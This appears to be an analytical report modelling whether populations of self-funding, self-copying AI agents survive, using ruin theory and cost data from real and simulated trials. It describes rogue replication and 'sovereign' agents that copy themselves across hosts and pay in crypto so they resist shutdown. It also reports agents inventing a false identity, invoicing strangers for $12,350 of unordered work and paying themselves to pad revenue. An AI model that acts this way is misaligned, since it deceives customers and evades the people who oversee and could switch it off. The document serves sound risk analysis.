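# Whether thin profit margins sustain a small population of self-funding AI agents or drive it to extinction

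## What a self-funding agent population is and what can become of it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites, writing and running code, sending messages and paying for services. For most agents, a user or a company pays for the model and the server, and the agent stops when the payments stop. A self-funding agent pays for its computing and services with money it earns. If it can also buy a second agent with its earnings, and the second can do the same, the agents form a population. Like a colony of birds, the population may grow, hold at some level or die out. The outcome depends heavily on how much each agent has left after paying its bills, which may be very little for many kinds of online work.

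People have begun to set up agents that try to fund themselves. In September 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, posted an email from an agent "about 12 days old" that was looking for paid freelance work to cover its token budget (model providers charge by the token, a small unit of text). *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes how Bronsdon then wrote to the agent and gave it a commission. This is the kind of arrangement this report examines, though one $8 sale is poor evidence that the agent covers its costs.

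The terminology is not settled. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, write of "infrastructural sovereignty" in decentralised AI. A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has the same main title, with the subtitle *The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) described the danger as agents that never stop. "Sovereign" in this usage emphasises the difficulty of shutting an agent down. "Self-funding" is narrower and means only that an agent covers its own bills, so a self-funding agent may still be easy to switch off.

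### Earning and copying

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without continuing human involvement. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, gets and spends its own money, can move or copy itself between hosts so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and changes its methods when conditions change.

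Money moves through such an agent in a loop. A customer pays for a piece of work, and the payment arrives in a cryptographic wallet, which anyone holding the secret key controls and which requires no bank account or proof of identity. From the wallet the agent pays for its model, its tools and its server. Some model resellers and cloud hosts accept cryptocurrency, so no human has to lend a card. Whatever remains stays in the wallet as protection against bad weeks. Qu and colleagues mention freelance jobs, automated publishing and trading as sources of income; what agents have actually earned from them is a matter for measurement. An agent counts as self-funding, on their account, when over a chosen period

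*expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + server rental + transaction fees + the cost of failed attempts.*

A second loop produces copies. Once the agent's savings exceed a set budget, it rents another server, sends its code and settings there, and starts a new instance, which can also earn, adapt and copy itself. Shutting down one instance then no longer ends the lineage. According to Qu and colleagues, the lineage persists when new working instances come online faster than platforms and authorities take existing ones down.

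They present the two conditions as successive stages, with break-even at the second of four levels and copying at the third. But an agent pays for both from the same money, so one that only just breaks even has, on average, nothing left to spend on copying. An invented agent serves as the example here and in every later calculation, and its figures are illustrative, not measured. It costs $10 a day to run and holds $300. A copy costs $600, of which $300 goes to the copy as its own starting money. Each day 0.5% of agents lose their account, so agents last 200 days on average. If the agent earns $11 a day on average, it makes a profit of $1 a day and needs 600 days to save for one copy. A population of such agents would shrink even though its average member made a profit, because most would lose their account before they could afford a copy.

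The race condition is also incomplete because it compares copying only with takedowns. It should count bankruptcies along with takedowns, since running out of money removes an agent from the population just as a platform ban does.

Qu and colleagues do not think that anyone has yet built a full self-sovereign agent. In the tests they cite, agents did badly on complete freelance projects. Small errors also pile up over long jobs, and agents that rewrite their own methods often break things that used to work. They also note the lack of benchmarks that measure revenue and cost together, so an agent can be counted as successful even when it spent more on tokens than the task paid. They answer the objection that self-sufficiency is too hard by arguing that a narrow line of work or intermittent periods of profit would be enough. That is a fair reply, but an agent with intermittent profits needs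 savings to cover its costs between good periods, and it will fail if one gap outlasts them.

### What to count

Agents can be counted in several ways, because one model can drive thousands of running programs and one program can start dozens of short-lived helpers. For questions of survival, the useful unit is an active agent that has its own money and the means to start another agent (code, keys and access to a host), even if it can't currently afford to.

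Agents count as separate units only if each has its own money, and Qu and colleagues describe three ways of arranging it. In the first, each copy has an independent wallet and keeps what it earns, so ten agents are ten units, and one can go bankrupt while the other nine carry on. In the second, all the copies draw on a single wallet that the developer set up. Ten such copies are financially one unit, because they go bankrupt together and the developer can end them all by withdrawing the funds. In the third, each copy has a private wallet but sends part of any surplus above a threshold to a wallet shared with the developer. These copies count separately, but the payment works like a tax and leaves less money for further copies. Qu and colleagues expect the second and third arrangements, which profit the developer, to appear first. If they are right, a census of running programs could badly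 overstate the number of units that can fail or survive on their own.

Four quantities and two events then describe the population.

- The **margin**, *m*, is an agent's average daily income minus its average daily running cost.
- The **reserve**, *R*, is the money the agent holds. Divided by the daily cost it gives the number of days the agent can run with no income: 30 for the invented agent.
- The **copy cost**, *K*, is everything a parent pays to start one more agent, including the money it hands over.
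- **Account loss** is the sudden end of an agent through a ban, theft, shutdown or failure, whatever the state of its finances. Its daily rate is the fourth quantity.

A birth happens when a copy of an agent starts running with its own money. Moving an agent to a new server with the same keys and wallet is not a birth, because the number of agents stays the same. An agent dies when its reserve reaches zero or it loses its account. A new agent that a human launches and pays for is closer to what ecologists call immigration than to a birth, and a group that depends on a steady supply of such launches is not self-sustaining, however long it lasts.

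### The rogue replication threat model

The concern is older than the term "self-sovereign". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces it to July 2023, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation". METR wanted to know whether agents built on language models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new difficulties outside the laboratory. The framework did not require an agent to escape its developer or steal its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. This affects the cost of copying, because an agent that rents its model over the internet only has to duplicate some code and fund a wallet, while an agent that runs its own model must also move the weights and pay for hardware able to run them.

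In 2024 the idea became METR's rogue replication threat model. METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes this threat model as concerning AI systems that can acquire the resources they need to operate independently of humans, maintain those resources, and evade attempts to shut them down. Such an agent must both earn revenue and keep it, and its growth depends on doing so against opponents such as fraud teams and the police. A self-funding agent need not be rogue in this sense, since it may work openly for customers who know they are hiring an AI. In terms of the quantities above, a rogue agent probably differs mainly in losing accounts at a higher rate, and crime may or may not bring a high enough margin to make up for those losses.

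METR judged in that evaluation that the threat was very unlikely to come from agents developed over the following six months if progress stayed on trend. In its most aggressive projection, OpenAI's models would by April 2026 succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert about 13 hours, which METR considered not enough to pose the threat. It also noted that agents did worse in messy, realistic settings than their test scores suggested. Earlier agents could solve hard coding problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. The forecast covers models only through spring 2026.

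By then METR had become less reassuring on the related question of rogue deployments, groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The finding applies only partly to self-funding agents, because an agent hidden on its developer's own computers can leave the developer to pay for it, and so may never need to earn more than it costs.

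### Three outcomes

The population is extinct when its last agent dies. No agent is then left to pay for a successor, so only a new launch from outside can restart the population. The population grows when agents start, on average, more than one successor each before they die. Growth continues until something, such as a shortage of paid work, stops it.

A small population that lasts is the outcome between these two. Qu and colleagues argue that even this would matter, because systems that are hard to shut down can have effects out of proportion to their number, as early malware did. They also hold that control by cloud providers and governments "affects prevalence, not existence". That claim is too general, because under their own race condition a lineage dies out if takedowns outpace copying. Whether a given amount of pressure leaves forty agents or none has to be calculated.

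Thin margins do not lead to the middle outcome, in which agents neither gain nor lose and the population neither grows nor shrinks. Explaining why requires a few terms from probability.

A **rate** is a chance per unit of time. If the rate of account loss is 0.5% a day, each agent has a one in 200 chance of losing its account on any given day, however long it has already run. Among 1,000 agents, about five would lose their accounts on the first day.

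A **standard deviation** measures how far a quantity typically varies from its average. The invented agent's daily income has a standard deviation of $15. This would be the case, for example, if it earned $32.50 on four days out of every thirteen, at random, and nothing on the other nine. Its income would then average exactly $10 a day, equal to its running cost, so its margin would be zero.

Each day, this agent's reserve rises by $22.50 or falls by $10, so it follows a **random walk**, a path made up of successive random steps. If the days are independent, the spread of possible results grows with the square root of time. Ignoring bankruptcy, the standard deviation of the total gain or loss is $150 after 100 days and $300 after 400. By then, ordinary bad luck can produce a loss as large as the whole reserve. The reserve also has no tendency to return to its starting level. An agent that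 has fallen to $100 is no more likely to earn tomorrow than one that has risen to $500.

An average outcome can differ considerably from a typical one. If agents lose their accounts at a rate of 0.5% a day, the average agent lasts 200 days, but half have lost theirs by day 139, because a few agents that last much longer raise the average.

### Why zero profit is not stability

A group of 100 of the invented agents, each with $300 and a margin of zero, starts with $30,000. Trading moves that total up and down but adds nothing on average. If an agent's money disappears with its account, account losses remove about 0.5% of the total every day, and each new copy uses up another $300 in set-up costs. After a year the expected total is at most about $4,800, enough to give 16 agents their starting reserve. Lucky agents will have bought copies along the way, but the group as a whole will not have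 earned back the money they spent.

If the agents earn just enough for births to match deaths, each at 0.5% a day, the average population size stays constant, but extinction is still the typical result. Of 1,000 separate populations that each start with one agent, about 646 are extinct after a year. The other 354 have about 2.8 agents apiece, which keeps the average at one. Larger populations take longer to die out, but their size still drifts at random, and under these rules every one eventually reaches zero.

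Nothing described so far pushes the population back toward a particular size. A population has an **equilibrium** if its size tends to return to some level after a small change. This requires births to exceed deaths below that level and fall short of them above it. Competition for work could have this effect. If customers offer a fixed amount of work, each agent that disappears leaves more for the rest, whose margins rise until they can afford copies again. In some forecasts, this kind of competition drives agents' pay down to bare subsistence, but that leaves open whether pay would stay high enough for agents to replace those that are lost. Even with an equilibrium, chance can eventually kill every member of a small population at once, so "lasting" always means lasting for some stated time.

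A judgement about any actual group of agents can therefore go in this order:

1. **The single agent.** Its margin, the variability of its income and its reserve determine how long it can expect to avoid bankruptcy.
2. **Copying against losses.** If an agent does not, on average, replace itself before it dies, the population is shrinking, and the remaining questions are mostly about how fast.
3. **Crowding.** Where copying does win, one asks how margins fall as numbers rise, and whether growth stops at an equilibrium.
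4. **Minimum size.** Some populations do worse when they are small, and a group below a certain size may shrink even where a larger one would hold.
5. **Shared shocks.** A price rise or a ban that hits all the agents in the same week can undo a calculation that treats their fates as separate.
6. **Comparison with data.** The results have to face the record of the few populations that people have actually run.

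## Measuring one agent's income, costs and variance

An agent's margin is its income minus its costs, but many published accounts of earning agents give only one of the two. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that posted more than 2,000 blog articles and earned about $200 in a week, roughly ten cents an article, but they don't give its costs. The agent was self-funding if an article cost eight cents to produce, but if it cost twelve, each one brought the agent closer to bankruptcy.

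A usable account covers a fixed period and includes every cost the agent would have to pay if nobody helped it. The largest is often inference, which means running the language model. The others are advertising and the server rent, tool subscriptions, fees and failed attempts in the break-even condition. Income includes only money that customers have paid and that the agent can spend.

Leaving out inference can hide most of an agent's loss. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 each, a computer, an email address and a way to take card payments, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They sent 2,797 emails, drew 11 genuine visitors and sold nothing. Their combined bank balances fell from $2,100 to $1,740, an apparent loss of $17 per agent per day. But those balances excluded about $2,800 of inference.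 Including it, the loss was about $3,160 over 21 agent-days, or $150 per agent per day. The lab stopped at least two runs early, so the true daily rate was somewhat higher. If the agents had paid for their own inference, $300 would have lasted about two days.

The same gap appears in an earlier 24-hour trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. One agent managed an iPhone app. The agent's cash fell by $99.50, but the lab put the loss at $447. The difference is presumably the cost of inference.

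None of these agents had much reason to save tokens, since somebody else paid for them. The $150 a day is therefore the price of heavy use of leading models, and an agent can run on far less. Qu and colleagues cite one cheap model that costs about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or $24 a day running continuously.

### Costs that stop during sleep and costs that do not

An agent can cut its costs by sleeping, which stops its inference bill but not its server rent or subscriptions. Almost every agent in the seven-model test chose to sleep for most of its 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. An account of an agent's costs should therefore list inference separately from rent and subscriptions.

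Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, build this separation into a simulated economy. Their agents hold "energy", which works like money, and each agent's balance changes daily by a simple rule:

*reserve tomorrow = reserve today − (cost per model call × number of calls) − daily charge + pay for accepted work + transfers received − transfers sent*

Each agent starts with 38 units, pays 0.08 units per call plus a fixed 3 units a day, and drops out when its balance reaches zero. Six agents share each simulated world and compete for three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the agents made 18,349 calls and earned 944 units over 791 agent-days. The average agent therefore earned 1.19 units a day and spent 1.86 on calls and 3 on the daily charge, a margin of −3.67 units a day. At that rate, 38 units last about ten days. The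 72 agents lasted 11 days on average.

An agent that slept, making no calls at all, would still have run out of funds on the thirteenth day, because the daily charge made up more than 60% of the agents' costs. The longest an agent without income can survive by sleeping is its reserve divided by its fixed daily cost.

A sleeping agent still spends money if it wakes regularly to check for messages. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet and at first woke them every five minutes. Each wake-up cost a few cents, and the overnight ones used up most of the daily budget, though the agents just went back to sleep. At three cents per wake-up, waking an agent every five minutes costs $8.64 a day, and waking it hourly costs 72 cents.

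One-off spending also needs to be recorded separately. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café that an agent managed for Andon Labs, a company that lets AI models run real businesses. In about a month the café took $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on setting up. Counting set-up spending as a daily cost makes the margin look worse than it will be later, but leaving it out makes a new agent look cheaper than it is. If every copy of the agent would have to spend the money again, it belongs in the copy cost.

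### The cost of a finished job

Customers pay for finished work, but an agent pays for every attempt. If it succeeds with probability *p* and can keep trying, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

*cost per success = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ p.*

Longer tasks raise the cost of each attempt and lower *p*. Suppose an agent spends $1 for every hour the task would take a person, and fails half of all five-hour tasks. Each completed five-hour task then costs $10. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour, the agent completes a quarter of ten-hour tasks, at $40 per completed task, and one in sixteen 20-hour tasks, at $320, which is 32 times the cost for a task four times as long. The risk may instead fall once an agent gets through the early stages. On one plausible curve of that kind, the agent completes 16% of 20-hour tasks, at $125 per completed task, which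 is still more than twelve times the cost of a five-hour task.

Human checking grows by the same multiple, because someone must check the failed attempts too. If every five hours of work needs one hour of checking at $30, checking adds $60 to the cost of the five-hour job and, under constant risk, $1,920 to the cost of the 20-hour one. If pay rises roughly in line with hours, an agent with a thin margin does best with short jobs, or with jobs such as coding, where a computer can test the work cheaply.

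Some jobs fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. One of the OpenLife agents, sami, kept a public record of its finances. According to *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026), the agent submitted four pieces of code in its first four days to a project offering rewards of up to $375. The project then disappeared from the web, and the agent earned nothing. An account that lists only paid jobs would leave out the cost of all four submissions.

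### Income that flatters the margin

One agent in the seven-model test sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to strangers who had not ordered anything. The lab cancelled them all. If invoices counted as revenue when sent, this agent would have had the most profitable business in the test. Another agent paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs rightly excluded from revenue. The agent in the iPhone trial spent its $99.50 on a service that recruits testers, and set up the campaign to give them an incentive to buy the app. Any resulting sales would have returned the agent's own money, less fees.

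Gifts are harder to spot because they can be mistaken for earnings. In one widely repeated story, a Japanese team gave six agents $600 each, five went broke, and the sixth, Sami, supported itself for five months. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* took this from a single thread on X and told readers to treat the details carefully. The experiment is OpenLife, and its own paper contradicts the claim of self-support. Masumori and colleagues report that no agent earned enough to continue once its $600 ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept all six running with a "basic income" of $15 a day. No agent earned any money outside an assigned task until day 85, when a stranger bought Sami's book of essays for $5, enough to cover eight hours of the allowance.

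The agent's own figures differ from the paper's. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife reports earning $50 from a single contract in its second week. The researchers do not mention this payment, possibly because they helped arrange the job. The $2,370 is exactly 79 days at $30, so it looks like a daily budget multiplied out rather than a metered bill. Under the paper's terms, the same period would cost about $1,140, and $50 covers only about 4% of even that smaller sum.

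OpenLife's researchers also gave their time to open accounts, repair failures and build features that the agents asked for. They explain that much of this was unavoidable, because websites demand phone numbers and proof of being human, which an agent cannot supply. A full account of an agent's costs should include this time. At $30 an hour, one hour a week would add $4.29 a day to the cost of an agent that otherwise costs $10 a day to run.

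A bank balance alone doesn't show an agent's profit margin, since an agent that starts with $300, spends $10 a day and earns nothing stays in credit for a month. Conway Research's *Automaton* is free software for agents that pay for their own servers and stop when the money is gone. Its documentation describes an AI that can earn its own existence, but gives no earnings. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post signed by Tiphis, an agent on Conway's cloud service, reports $7.61 of credit after more than 230 hours. It lists "revenue models that actually work", including technical articles that readers can tip, but doesn't give the income from any of them. Without the opening balance and any later deposits, the $7.61 could be what remains of $10 or of $1,000.

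Money paid out of curiosity counts as income but may not last. In March 2026, itsMeBennyB (2026) described giving an agent $50 and telling it to buy its own computer, which the owner says it did. One commenter noted that buyers had paid well above zero for a set of prompts offered for free. Curiosity probably also motivated the $8 commission for an agent's account of its "life". Such customers pay partly because the seller is unusual, so additional copies of the agent would probably earn less from them. For a population, novelty income is best recorded on a separate line.

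### Variance and the largest payment

Two agents with the same average income can have very different risks of bankruptcy. The invented agent earns $32.50 on four days in thirteen, at random. Suppose another earns $300 on one day in thirty, also at random. Both average $10 a day, but the standard deviation of daily income is $15 for the first and $54 for the second. If each starts with $300 and spends $10 a day, the chance of going bankrupt on day 30 without receiving a payment is about one in 60,000 for the first and 36% for the second.

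A month's record would also give a poor estimate of the second agent's average income. In 36% of months it receives no payments, in 37% it receives one, and in the rest two or more, so its measured income is $0, $10 or at least $20 a day. The measured standard deviation can't be relied on to show this variability, because it is zero in a month without payments. An account should therefore also record the largest single payment and the longest gap between payments. A quick test is to recalculate the margin without the largest payment, which for sami's first 79 days leaves no income.

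The newest real-money trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, shows how much a single case can affect the spread. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each ran five online businesses for 77 hours from 30 November 2026, with $1,000 in each business. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, or $57 per business per day, before the cost of inference, which Andon Labs did not publish.

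| Model | Average loss per business | Standard deviation across its five businesses | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $89 | $95 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $203 | $171 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | $256 | $73 | 1 |

Claude's largest loss, $503, came from a business selling same-day funeral programmes, which also had the highest revenue of the fifteen, $338 from two sales. Without it, Claude's average loss falls to $128 and the standard deviation falls from $171 to $37. These figures describe differences between businesses, not daily variation within one. If Claude's five businesses were equally good and each day's result were independent of the others, dividing $171 by the square root of 3.2 days would give a daily standard deviation of about $95. Neither condition is likely to hold, so a day-by-day record of each agent would give a much better estimate.

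Astra came first by spending only $65 per business on advertising, though it sold nothing. Low spending slows the loss of money but cannot end it without sales. Claude's businesses spent about $1,711 to take in $698, but they may have been closer to breaking even than that sounds. Faisal reports that 1.7% of clicks on Claude's adverts led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, with the same clicks and prices, revenue would have been about $1,640, though the agents would still have had to pay for inference.

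Three days is too short to measure a thin margin. The average of *n* independent days typically differs from the true average by the standard deviation divided by √*n*. With a daily standard deviation of $15, the error is about $8.70 after three days and $2.70 after thirty. The usual rule is that a margin must be at least twice this error to be distinguished from zero, which takes 900 days for a margin of $1 a day. An agent that loses its account after 200 days on average will probably not last that long. Pooling records from 100 similar agents would cut the 900 days to nine, but only if the agents' daily results were independent of one another.

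### Simulated markets and reports of profit

Simulations are cheaper and safer than live trials, but the designer decides, directly or indirectly, how easily an agent can earn. In Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Paras Chopra told two agents to make money or "die" when their tokens ran out. Every $100 earned would buy a million more tokens. One agent started with 10,000 tokens, worth $1 at that price, and the other with a million. Another language model simulated the internet, generating search results, websites and emails.

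Neither agent earned anything. The agent with the smaller budget kept checking how much remained, grouped its actions to save tokens and ruled out work it didn't have enough tokens to finish. It gave up with 418 tokens left. The agent with the larger budget explored more widely and submitted five answers for a possible $10 tip, which it did not receive. It also invented a name, a birth date and a work history for application forms. Its run ended when it reached the 50-turn limit, before its budget ran out.

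With only two runs, the difference between the agents may be due to chance. Both agents also suspected early on that their world was simulated, so they may have behaved differently from agents that believed the money was real. A language model played the customers, so the lack of income is weak evidence about real customers. The runs do suggest that a small reserve affects which jobs an agent attempts, so its margin may depend partly on how much money it already holds.

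A simulation can overstate an agent's income. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, or about $42 per simulated day. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in Andon Labs' real-money trial.

The strongest evidence that an agent can be profitable comes from Project Vend, a real shop run by an AI. In the first phase, the AI sold goods in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money. Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed the model and the set-up. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the business was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", but he gave no figures for profit or inference costs. The shop also sold to an AI company's staff in their own office, an advantage that few self-funding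 agents would have. It may well have covered its costs, but no trial that published a full account has yet shown an agent doing so.

### The running example

The invented agent needs fixed values so that later results can build on one another.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Running cost | $10 a day |
| Standard deviation of daily income | $15 |
| Reserve, *R* | $300, or 30 days without income |
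| Copy cost, *K* | $600, of which $300 becomes the copy's reserve |
| Account loss | 0.5% of agents a day, or an average of 200 days per agent |

These figures are illustrative. The running cost is low but not absurd. It is two thirds of the OpenLife allowance, and would pay for ten hours a day of the cheap model that Qu and colleagues cite. It includes every item in the account, with help at its full price. The standard deviation favours the agent because it implies frequent small payments, while sami's income came in two payments more than two months apart. The calculations also treat each day's income as independent of the last, although a ban from a marketplace can stop income for weeks. No trial has measured a rate of account loss. Sami lost its accounts on two publishing sites within about 40 days, but these were accounts for earning money, and the agent kept running without them.

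The margin, *m*, has no fixed value. One could hardly distinguish a margin of $1 a day from zero in a real account, but the agent's chances of avoiding bankruptcy depend on the difference.

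## Calculating how long one agent lasts

The invented agent has about a 7% chance of ever going bankrupt if its margin is $1 a day, but is certain to go bankrupt eventually if its margin is zero. Both figures leave out account loss for now and come from a result about gambling called gambler's ruin. A gambler who keeps playing a fair game against a casino with unlimited money eventually loses everything, because a random walk with no upward drift always reaches zero. If the gambler has an edge, early winnings may grow too large for later bad luck to wipe out. The agent's reserve behaves like the gambler's money, changing each day by an amount that averages *m* and has a standard deviation of σ, which is $15 here.

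The size of the chance follows from a short argument. To lose $600, an agent must first lose $300 and then lose another $300. If each day's luck is independent of the last, the second loss is as likely as the first, so doubling the reserve squares the chance of bankruptcy. Only an exponential function behaves this way, so the chance must be exp(−*wR*) for some number *w*. To find *w*, one uses the fact that the chance of bankruptcy today equals the average of tomorrow's chances over all the results the day could bring. For a daily profit *X*, this means that exp(−*wX*) must average 1. When daily changes are small compared with the reserve, that average is close to 1 − *wm* + *w*²σ²/2, which equals 1 when *w* = 2*m*/σ². So for a positive margin,

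*chance of ever going bankrupt = exp(−2mR/σ²),*

and for a zero or negative margin the chance is 1. Bohman, in *Risk Theory and Wiener Processes*, reaches the same formula for an insurance company whose reserve is large compared with any single claim.

For the invented agent, the chance of bankruptcy is 26% at a margin of $0.50 a day, 7% at $1 and 0.5% at $2. Insurers often choose an acceptable risk first and then calculate the capital needed to achieve it, as Lemvig (2023) explains in the lecture notes *Stochastic Processes in Non-Life Insurance (SkadeStok)*. To keep the risk of bankruptcy at 1%, the agent would need a reserve of $518 at a margin of $1 a day, $1,036 at $0.50 and about $5,200 at $0.10.

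### Bankruptcy at zero margin

An agent with a margin of exactly zero meets the break-even condition of Qu and colleagues. It is certain to go bankrupt, but this can take years.

The timing comes from a symmetry argument that Huseby, in *STK2130*, a set of University of Oslo lecture slides, uses for random walks without drift. Suppose the agent could carry on with a negative balance. Once it had reached zero, it would be equally likely to be above or below zero on any later day. The chance that it has reached zero by day *t* is therefore twice the chance that its balance is below zero on day *t*:

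*chance of bankruptcy by day t = 2Φ(−R/(σ√t)),*

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*. By this formula, 5% of zero-margin agents go bankrupt within 100 days and 30% within a year. Half are gone by about day 880, but 26% are still running after ten years. The mean time to bankruptcy is infinite, because the share of survivors shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*t*. An agent that loses money on average has no such long tail: at a margin of −$1 a day, its mean time to bankruptcy is 300 days, its reserve divided by its daily loss.

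A zero-margin agent would need $738, or 74 days of costs, to have a 99% chance of avoiding bankruptcy for a year. Bohman calculates a similar figure for an insurer that makes no profit and has 10,000 claims a year. To have the same chance of lasting 25 years, it needs a reserve equal to 130% of its annual premiums. An insurer ten times larger needs only 41%, because more of its good and bad luck cancels out. Ten agents sharing a wallet would likewise be much safer from ordinary bad luck than ten with separate wallets, as long as their bad days did not coincide.

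### The Cramér–Lundberg model and uneven money

The simple formula uses only the average and standard deviation of daily profit. Insurers have long needed more detail, because they face claims of very different sizes. Filip Lundberg introduced their standard model in his doctoral thesis of 1903, and Harald Cramér gave it a rigorous foundation in the 1930s. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, an insurer starts with capital *u*, collects premiums at a steady rate *c* and pays claims that arrive at random:

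*capital at time t = u + ct − all claims paid so far.*

A claim is equally likely at any moment, and the sizes of claims are independent. If premiums do not exceed average claims, ruin is certain. If they do, the chance of ruin is below exp(−*wu*) by Lundberg's inequality, where *w* solves the same kind of equation as before, but with the full distribution of claims instead of its mean and standard deviation.

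An agent usually has the opposite pattern, with steady costs and irregular income. Avanzi and Gerber call this the "dual" model in *Optimal Dividends in the Dual Model with Diffusion* and suggest that it fits a company that specialises in inventions and discoveries, which pays its expenses continuously and earns money only when it finds something. Ruin is again certain if average gains do not exceed expenses. *Ruin and dividend measures in the renewal dual risk model* (2021) extends this to gains that arrive at less regular intervals than the basic model allows.

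Rare, large payments hurt an agent mainly by raising σ. The agent that receives $300 on about one day in thirty has a standard deviation of $54. With a margin of $0.50 and a $300 reserve, its chance of eventual bankruptcy is 90%, compared with 26% for the invented agent. It would need a reserve of almost $3,900 to lower the risk to 26%. The formula is accurate here if one knows σ, but it understates the risk in the first weeks. At zero margin, it gives a 31% chance of bankruptcy by day 30, while the true chance is 36%.

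Sudden bills can make the formula greatly underestimate the risk of bankruptcy, even when σ is known exactly. Suppose an agent makes a steady $2.75 a day after ordinary costs, but about once every 200 days it gets an unexpected bill, perhaps because a fault made it call its model thousands of times overnight. The bills average $150 and are exponentially distributed, so most are small and about one in seven exceeds $300. The agent's daily margin then averages $2 with a standard deviation of $15, and the simple formula gives it a 0.5% chance of bankruptcy. Lemvig's exact solution for exponentially distributed losses gives 6.4%, about thirteen times as high.

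Bills may be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are more common than the exponential distribution allows. No suitable *w* then exists, and Lundberg's inequality no longer applies. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives the standard results for both cases. With moderate bills, the chance of ruin falls exponentially as the reserve grows, so doubling a reserve that leaves a 1% risk cuts the risk to roughly 0.01%. With heavy-tailed bills, it falls much more slowly. If the chance of a bill larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*³, doubling a large reserve only divides the risk by four. Lemvig notes that moderate bills ruin a company gradually, while heavy-tailed ones ruin it through a single large bill. An agent exposed to heavy-tailed bills could therefore appear financially sound the day before it failed. A spending limit agreed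 with its model provider would probably protect it better than a larger reserve.

The simple formula also assumes that a bad day doesn't make the next day worse, which is wrong for an agent whose main marketplace has suspended it. Cossette, Marceau and Maume-Deschamps (2009), in *Adjustment coefficient for risk processes in some dependent contexts*, simulated a company for 10,000 periods, with 30% of each period's result carrying over into the next. Treating the periods as independent gave an estimate of 0.45 for *w*, but the true value was 0.26. A company relying on that estimate would need 73% more capital than it thought. When daily changes are small, a carry-over of *a* multiplies *w* by (1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*). For the invented agent, a 30% carry-over would raise the chance of bankruptcy from 26% to 49% at a margin of $0.50, and from 0.5% to about 6% at $2.

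*Ruin problems for risk processes with dependent phase-type claims* (2020) also reports higher ruin probabilities when severe claims tend to follow one another, provided the initial reserve is large enough. In *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026), where claims can trigger further claims, *w* stays the same or falls as the triggering becomes stronger. This is weaker evidence about streaks, because stronger triggering also increases the total number of claims, and so the average cost. Dependence can also lower the risk of ruin. In another simulation by Cossette and colleagues, any large gain or loss tended to make the next result better, and *w* was 1.21, compared with 0.8 under independence. An agent that cut its spending after a bad week might get a similar benefit.

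Late payment uses up part of an agent's reserve even without bad luck. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 language models each ran an online shop for a simulated year, five times. The shops began with ¥100,000, and revenue from each sale spent nine days in escrow. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, including two with GPT-5.5 that failed on day 17, before receiving any revenue. If the invented agent had to wait nine days for its first income, it would spend $90 in the meantime and have $210 left. At a margin of $0.50, its chance of bankruptcy would rise from 26% to 39%.

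The shops had some credit, since a run ended only after ten consecutive mornings with an overdrawn bank account. Seven of the 17 runs that were ever overdrawn recovered. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn days, the agent had enough money in its sales wallet to cover the shortfall but had not transferred it. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) mentions a similar idea in ruin theory, "Parisian ruin", which occurs only when a balance stays negative for long enough. In *The optimal dividend barrier in the Gamma-Omega model*, Albrecher, Gerber and Shiu also distinguish ruin (a negative balance) from bankruptcy (the end of the business). For an agent that buys its computing with prepaid credit, ruin and bankruptcy happen at nearly the same time.

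### Spending the surplus on copies

An agent with a positive margin escapes bankruptcy only if its reserve grows forever. Lemvig considers this a weakness of the Cramér–Lundberg model, since real shareholders would want some of the money. A population of agents also has to spend some of it to pay for new copies.

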